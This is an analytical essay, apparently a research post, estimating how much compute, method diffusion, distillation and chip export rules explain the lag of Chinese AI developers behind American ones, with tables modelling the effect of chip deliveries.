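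If Liang was right, half of the disadvantage, on a log scale, came from data, so a Chinese developer that copied every American architecture and training method would still have needed twice the compute.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought that keeping models closed gave the leading developers only a brief advantage, because rivals could reproduce anything given time and money. He said that DeepSeek's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem.

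Liang had reasons to play down the deficit, since he was promoting his company as an original developer in a field of imitators and wanted to attract researchers. His estimate that the best Chinese models wasted three-quarters of their compute is more credible because admitting this did not obviously help him. It is still one person's round number, and he didn't explain how he arrived at it.

### The minutes of the 2026 investor meeting

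Two years later, Liang reportedly attributed all differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. The claim comes from minutes of a meeting with investors in DeepSeek's latest funding round, which Zhang describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about one-twentieth of their compute. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine when Zhang's article appeared in July 2026, and secondary reports of them differ.

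If the figures are right, they only partly support the claim that compute explains the whole gap. A 12-month lag equals a 15-fold gap. Dividing that by a compute ratio of 20 gives 0.75, which would make DeepSeek's methods slightly better than the leaders'. An 18-month lag equals a 58-fold gap, and dividing that by 20 gives 2.9, which would make its methods almost a year old. Compute would account for the whole gap only if the lag were about 13 months.

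The one-twentieth figure is also ambiguous. According to the minutes, DeepSeek got "comparable results" with that share of the compute, which could mean that it matched the leaders' models of 12 to 18 months ago with a twentieth of the compute those models had used. In that case, DeepSeek would be 20 times as efficient as the leaders were then, and still four to seven times as efficient as they are now. That seems implausible unless much of the saving comes from distillation.

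The calculation is also less certain because most of DeepSeek's computing resources, equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, had arrived in the previous two months. The models it had already released must have been trained with a smaller supply. If the one-twentieth figure describes the new supply, the ratio behind those models was probably more than 40, and the disadvantage in methods would fall to between 0.4 and 1.5, or lower.

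According to the minutes, Liang also compared model sizes. The largest American models supposedly use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the most advanced Chinese ones use tens of billions, roughly a tenth as many. Training the American models on the same amount of text would take about ten times the compute, and more if the amount of text grew with model size. American companies don't publish these sizes, so Liang's 800 billion figure is presumably an estimate or a rumour.

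Liang's estimate of a 12 to 18 month lag is much longer than most measured lags. He was describing DeepSeek alone, while the measurements use the best Chinese model, and he may have been comparing it with models that the American companies had not released. He was also speaking to investors, and a founder who wants money for chips benefits from telling them that chips are all he lacks and that he is far behind. In 2024 he had said that money wasn't the problem. DeepSeek's first outside funding round had since raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), yet he reportedly said that even spending all of it on compute would not pay for training a model as large as the largest American ones.

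DeepSeek's target is to trail the leading developers by three to six months. If they have 20 times as much compute, DeepSeek would have to appear five to ten times as efficient as they are to meet that target. With ordinary methods, it could do so only if their compute advantage fell to between two and four times.

The minutes also give an optimistic account of Huawei's chips, describing its newest system as comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and attributing the shortage to production capacity. However, Mint reported in January that DeepSeek had tried to develop its new flagship model on chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, found the results unacceptable and used Nvidia chips for some of the training.

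### Tang Jie and Justin Lin

In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing that the gap with the United States might be widening. But on the scores available then, models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had come within as little as four months of the best American ones, compared with an average of seven months in earlier years, according to Mint. Tang may have been thinking of leading American developers' unreleased models or their growing supply of chips.

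Tang was more optimistic in June, just after Zhipu released GLM-5.2. When Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", the Hindustan Times reported. This doesn't strictly contradict his January warning, because Musk was talking about the frontier of June 2026, and the frontier would have advanced by the time China reached that level. But in June Tang had a new product to promote, and Zhipu was a listed company whose value had risen about tenfold since January. His January warning, made within days of the share listing, served his interests less and deserves more weight.

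At the same conference, Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, named chip-manufacturing capacity as the main bottleneck. Few people have seen both a leading American AI company and a Chinese one from the inside. But it would have been awkward for him to name missing techniques instead, since Tencent had presumably hired him for what he knew.

Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less, though this was a guess he made on the spot. He was pessimistic because, he said, American companies devote a huge amount of compute to research on the next generation of models, while serving customers takes most of Alibaba's. Lin's team competes with Alibaba's cloud customers for chips, so he had an interest in complaining publicly, but the complaint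 is plausible. A company's total compute would not show how little is left for research.

If a leader had ten times Alibaba's compute and spent half of it on research, while Alibaba could spare only a fifth of its own, the leader would have 25 times as much research compute. If Alibaba then got enough chips to increase its total compute fivefold, but customers still used four-fifths of it, the research ratio would fall to 5. If Alibaba also raised the share for research to half, the ratio would fall to 2.

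## What a supply of chips would buy at different speeds of diffusion

If a Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute got five times as many chips, it would still be four to eleven months behind, based on the available estimates of how far its methods lag. The chips would reduce its lag by about seven months, or about five if the laboratory lacked a technique that matters more in larger runs. Both gains assume that it could put every chip to work at once, so they are upper limits unless the chips also speed up its research.

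### Four illustrations

The table applies the gap formula to four laboratories that differ only in their methods. As before, the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold. None of the rows is a forecast.

| The laboratory's methods | Gap before | Compute's share of that gap | Gap after | Months behind before | Months behind after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
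| 2.5 months old (1.26 times less efficient) | 12.6 | 91% | 2.5 | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| 9 months old (2.3 times less efficient) | 23 | 74% | 4.6 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| 4 times less efficient | 40 | 62% | 8 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| 2.5 months old, and missing one scale-dependent technique | 38 | 63% | 12 | 16.1 | 10.9 |

The 2.5-month figure is Buck's guess at how far company insiders' knowledge is ahead of his own, and it is probably too short for training methods. Nine months is the upper end of the diffusion lag that measured capability lags imply, and the fourfold disadvantage is Liang Wenfeng's 2024 estimate. The missing technique is a hypothetical one that triples efficiency at the laboratory's present scale. Its advantage grows with scale as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, so it multiplies efficiency by 4.7 in runs five times larger.

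The laboratory with Liang's deficit and the one with the missing technique start out almost equally far behind, but after the chip delivery, one has a gap of 8 and the other a gap of 12. Today's gap alone is therefore not enough to predict how much the chips would help a laboratory.

The table leaves out distillation. If training on a stronger model's outputs cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, every lag in the table would be almost five months shorter. The laboratory with nine-month-old methods would then be nine months behind today, which is about how far behind the best Chinese models are in private tests. After the delivery it would be less than two months behind, but that figure is too optimistic because a student model gains less from its teacher as it approaches the teacher's level. The saving would therefore shrink as the chips brought the laboratory closer.

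A laboratory with six-month-old methods ends up 5.5 months behind after a fivefold delivery of chips. Changing one input at a time from this baseline shows which assumption matters most.

| Input | Range | Months behind after the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the delivery | compute doubles, or grows tenfold | 9.6 to 2.4 |
| Compute ratio beforehand | 5 to 20 | 2.4 to 8.6 |
| Disadvantage in methods | 1.26 to 4 | 4.1 to 9.2 |
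| Saving from distillation | none, or threefold | 5.5 to 0.6 |
| Leader's yearly gain in efficiency | 3 to 10 | 5.5 to 5.7 |

The number of chips matters most, though the ranking depends on how wide a range one allows for each input. The speed of diffusion, which determines the disadvantage in methods, matters nearly as much as the compute ratio. Researchers disagree widely about the rate of algorithmic progress, but it hardly affects a lag measured in months.

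### How large a delivery could be

A fivefold increase in computing power is realistic for one laboratory but not for China as a whole. The Institute for Progress estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture that year. These exports would increase the supply fivefold if China had only its domestic production. But the institute counted 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026, including rented and smuggled chips, and a million H200s would add little more than a fifth to that total. Spread evenly across all Chinese developers, they would make up less than a month of the lag.

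The Council on Foreign Relations considered a delivery of three million H200s, more computing power than China could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The delivery would increase the same total by about two-thirds and make up a little over two months of the lag. Raising the total fivefold would take about 18 million H200s.

A single company would need far fewer chips. If the reported minutes of its investor meeting are genuine, most of DeepSeek's computing power in mid-2026 came from a recent addition equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. About 80,000 more, less than a tenth of what the January rule could allow, would give it a fivefold increase. How much a shipment helps the best Chinese laboratory therefore depends a good deal on who gets the chips.

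Some of the more alarming figures compare only new chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 from at least 21-fold to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. This comparison leaves out most of the chips that American companies already own, so it overstates how close the two countries would be when the shipments ended.

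### What a delay costs

A delivery is a fixed number of chips, so it loses value as the leader's compute grows. Suppose the laboratory's ordinary supply grows fivefold a year, like the leader's, and a single delivery adds four times the laboratory's present compute. The benefit then depends on when the laboratory finishes a model trained with those chips.

| Time from delivery to finished model | Compute ratio by then | Months made up |
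|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7.1 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 9 months | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 8.6 | 0.7 |

If building a cluster took six months and training a model took three, the delay would halve the gain from the chips. Fast diffusion helps a little, because a laboratory that already knows which methods work can begin its main run as soon as the cluster is ready. If it needed three more months of tests, it would lose another month of the gain. A buyer who wanted to keep the full seven-month gain would need a new and larger delivery every year.

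Politics can cause longer delays than construction. A year after President Trump said he would allow H200 sales, many of the chips were reportedly still in Hong Kong. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, cites Reuters reports that sales repeatedly stalled even after formal approval. It also finds a widespread view in China that dependence on imported chips would leave the country's AI industry exposed to changes in US policy. Permitted chips may therefore arrive late, or buyers may never accept them.

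### Chips that do not become training runs

Large clusters are hard to build from weak chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and make it harder to divide the work among the chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical places with the same total computing power. One has about 1.55 million chips. The other has about seven million, but only some 50,000 of them are frontier chips, and they are scattered across several clusters. Most of the rest are old or better suited to running models than to training them. Comparing national totals would hide the fact that the second place could put far less of its compute into one training run.

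Developers also differ in their experience with large clusters. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other companies in China, all large technology companies, had that many. DeepSeek would probably leave a smaller share of newly delivered chips idle than a start-up that had never run a cluster of that size.

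Customers also take a share of new compute. In 2025 Tencent kept its scarce AI chips for its own use, which held back its cloud business. By the third quarter of 2026 it was giving more compute to customers who rent chips or pay to use its models, its chief executive said in The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. If a delivery raised a laboratory's compute fivefold but half of the added compute went to customers, the compute left for training would grow threefold, and the laboratory would make up about five months instead of seven.

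RAND thinks China needs chips most for this use. It compares compute to factory equipment: a company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but not many products in large volumes. On that view, a laboratory short of chips will protect its main training run and cut back on experiments and customers. It would use new chips first to restore what it had cut, so its next flagship model would improve by less than the formula implies.

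### Chips that speed up research

A laboratory might gain more in the long run from running more experiments than from training one larger model. In a reply on the forum thread *archimedes's shortform*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AI companies in general would be roughly indifferent between doubling their compute and having staff who worked 1.6 times as fast. If that ratio held for larger increases, a delivery of chips that multiplied a laboratory's compute by five would help its research as much as having staff who worked three times as fast. Greenblatt agreed with archimedes that researchers are probably somewhat more important than compute for algorithmic progress, which could favour Chinese companies, since they can hire more people for the same money. But he doubted that adding people works as well as adding chips.

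Extra experiments would help most where the laboratory has the most left to learn. If they cut Liang's deficit from fourfold to twofold, the gap would fall from 40 to 4 and the laboratory would make up ten months instead of seven. Halving a 2.5-month lag would add only two or three weeks to the gain. These benefits also take time, whereas a larger training run can start as soon as the cluster works.

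A supply of chips may also help China keep its researchers. A Shanghai investor quoted by the Hindustan Times worries that the country's best engineers may change jobs or move abroad if they have too few chips to work with.

### Whether efficiency would carry over

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference, even with distillation. It doubted that copying techniques comes close to offsetting a tenfold gap, partly because knowledge and staff move in both directions, but allowed that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models might do so. It guessed, with low confidence, that the lag in capabilities has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too. If so, a large delivery of chips should shorten the lag.

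Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because finding them requires experiments that run on chips. It claims that closing the loopholes in the chip controls and curbing distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. Anthropic lobbies for both measures and would gain commercially from them.

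The lower end of that range, a 12-month lead, is easy to reproduce. It corresponds to a 15-fold gap. Anthropic's compute ratio of 11 accounts for nearly all of that, and a diffusion lag of three or four months accounts for the rest, as long as distillation has stopped. The upper end, a 24-month lead, needs a 225-fold gap. Even a compute ratio of 50 and a fourfold disadvantage in methods would produce only a 200-fold gap, slightly short of that. So the upper end requires Chinese laboratories to lose nearly all their foreign chips and also to fall as far behind in methods as Liang thought they were in 2024.

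Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar range while assuming that most advances spread quickly. It equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Growth in training compute alone would give a lead of 17 months, since a leader whose compute grows fivefold a year takes that long to increase it tenfold. But if a follower gets new techniques as soon as the leader does, it can match the leader's older models sooner, and the lead shrinks to about ten months.

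Others expect restricted laboratories to do better than this with new chips, because they have learned to get more out of each one. Freifeld's *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US national security official who opposed the sales. He said that if America gives away its advantage in computing power, "best case is, it's like a tie. Worst case, we fall behind." He did not say why America might fall behind with equal chips, but one reason could be that Chinese developers use them better.

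The measured lags are the best evidence for this view. Chinese models have trailed the leaders by seven months on average. Given that the leaders have ten times as much compute, this lag implies that Chinese developers get about twice as much from each operation. If new chips multiplied Chinese developers' compute by five, the leaders would have only twice as much, and Chinese developers would draw level if they kept their efficiency advantage.

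Compute-restricted developers probably wouldn't keep all of their apparent efficiency advantage if they had more chips. The techniques that DeepSeek and Moonshot published would still save compute in a larger cluster, but the leaders can use them too. Distillation and tuning to public tests seem to account for most of the apparent advantage. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, and tuning to tests raises scores more than ability. New chips would help a laboratory that relied on these two methods, but its weaker training techniques would probably limit its progress as it neared the frontier.

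### The November 2026 rule as a test in reverse

The rule on rented chips reduces Chinese developers' access to compute but not to papers and open weights. If compute is the main constraint, they should fall further behind. Bloomberg has reported spare computing capacity in Asian data centres since the rule came in, according to Tom's Hardware, so Chinese developers seem to have lost some of their rented compute.

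The early signs point to slower progress. Tencent expects its next model to take longer, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. The details about Zhipu and Moonshot come from unnamed people cited in a Reuters report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

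The rule can have caused very little of this so far, because existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to get licences and many rental arrangements may continue until then. Tencent was also short of chips well before the rule. *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (郑, 2026) reports that Tang Daosheng, a senior Tencent executive, wrote in a company magazine in August that a severe shortage of compute had already slowed model training.

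American companies were also cracking down on distillation in the same months. One of the people who spoke to Reuters partly blamed GLM-5.5's delay on better safeguards against distillation, and expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027. Tom's Hardware cited Reuters but attributed the delay to reduced access to chips. Its estimate that the Chinese lag could reach nine months also depends on distillation becoming harder. Losing a threefold saving from distillation could cause a lag that long without any loss of chips.

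The rule's own effect on the national lag may be much smaller. If China lost all its rented compute, which the Institute for Progress puts at nearly a quarter of the total, and replaced none of it, the formula gives an extra lag of about one month. With ChinaTalk's estimate that rented chips make up a third of the compute suitable for frontier training, the extra lag is almost two months. Nobody could detect a change that small in a lag that has varied between four and fourteen months since 2023, especially while distillation was also changing. ChinaTalk's estimate of the value of remote access was much higher, at six months of American lead. The loss could approach six months if China would otherwise have rented most of its new chips.

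A comparison among Chinese companies would be more informative, because the crackdown on distillation affects all of them, while the loss of rented chips affects some much more than others. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, whereas Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly have large stockpiles of chips. If Moonshot fell behind those three during 2027, the loss of rented chips would be the likely reason. If all four lost ground, the crackdown on distillation would be a better explanation. The comparison would be imperfect, because Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained models in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, and Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe. Moonshot has also begun distilling Google's and Meta's models now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to use.

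Such a comparison would need to account for how often developers release models. If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be three months older on average, so its average lag would grow by three months even if each model were as close to the frontier at release as the one before.

The papers that still circulate may also become less useful, since a laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer of the techniques it reads about. But scarcity may also push developers to find more efficient methods themselves. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times. Zhipu had a strong incentive to present the result favorably, because its larger model was late. If outside tests confirmed the claim,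 that would suggest a developer short of chips can find large efficiency gains on its own.

### When AI does the research

All these estimates assume that the leaders keep inventing techniques at about the present rate. That rate could rise if AI systems took over much of the research, and the leaders have the best systems and the most chips to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected these gains to grow within a few years and to widen the lag in capabilities even if the compute gap stayed the same.

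If research sped up, the same diffusion lag would leave a follower further behind. With a six-month lag and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the leader's methods are 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. If research ran five times as fast, they would be almost 16 times as efficient, and the follower would have to cut its lag to about five weeks to keep the gap at 1.7. A fivefold increase in the follower's chips would make up less than three months instead of seven, because the leader would improve by the same factor in that time.

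The lag could also grow. People spread techniques when they talk or change jobs, and if AI systems found most techniques, fewer people would understand each one. Buck also expects gossip to dwindle. If the leading company delayed its releases, as he thinks it might, rivals would have fewer finished products to learn from or distil. Theft might become more valuable, though, because AI systems that do research leave their code and results in files, and a thief could copy months of work at once.

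Followers can also use AI for research. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their own work, and a strong open model could help any of them test a rival's published method or reconstruct an unpublished one. How much a follower gained would depend on its chips because, as RAND points out, a country's compute determines how many AI workers it can employ, including AI researchers. More chips don't give a laboratory more researchers at present, but with automated research, a laboratory that received five times as many chips could run five times as many AI researchers, though they would be only as good as the models it could train or obtain.
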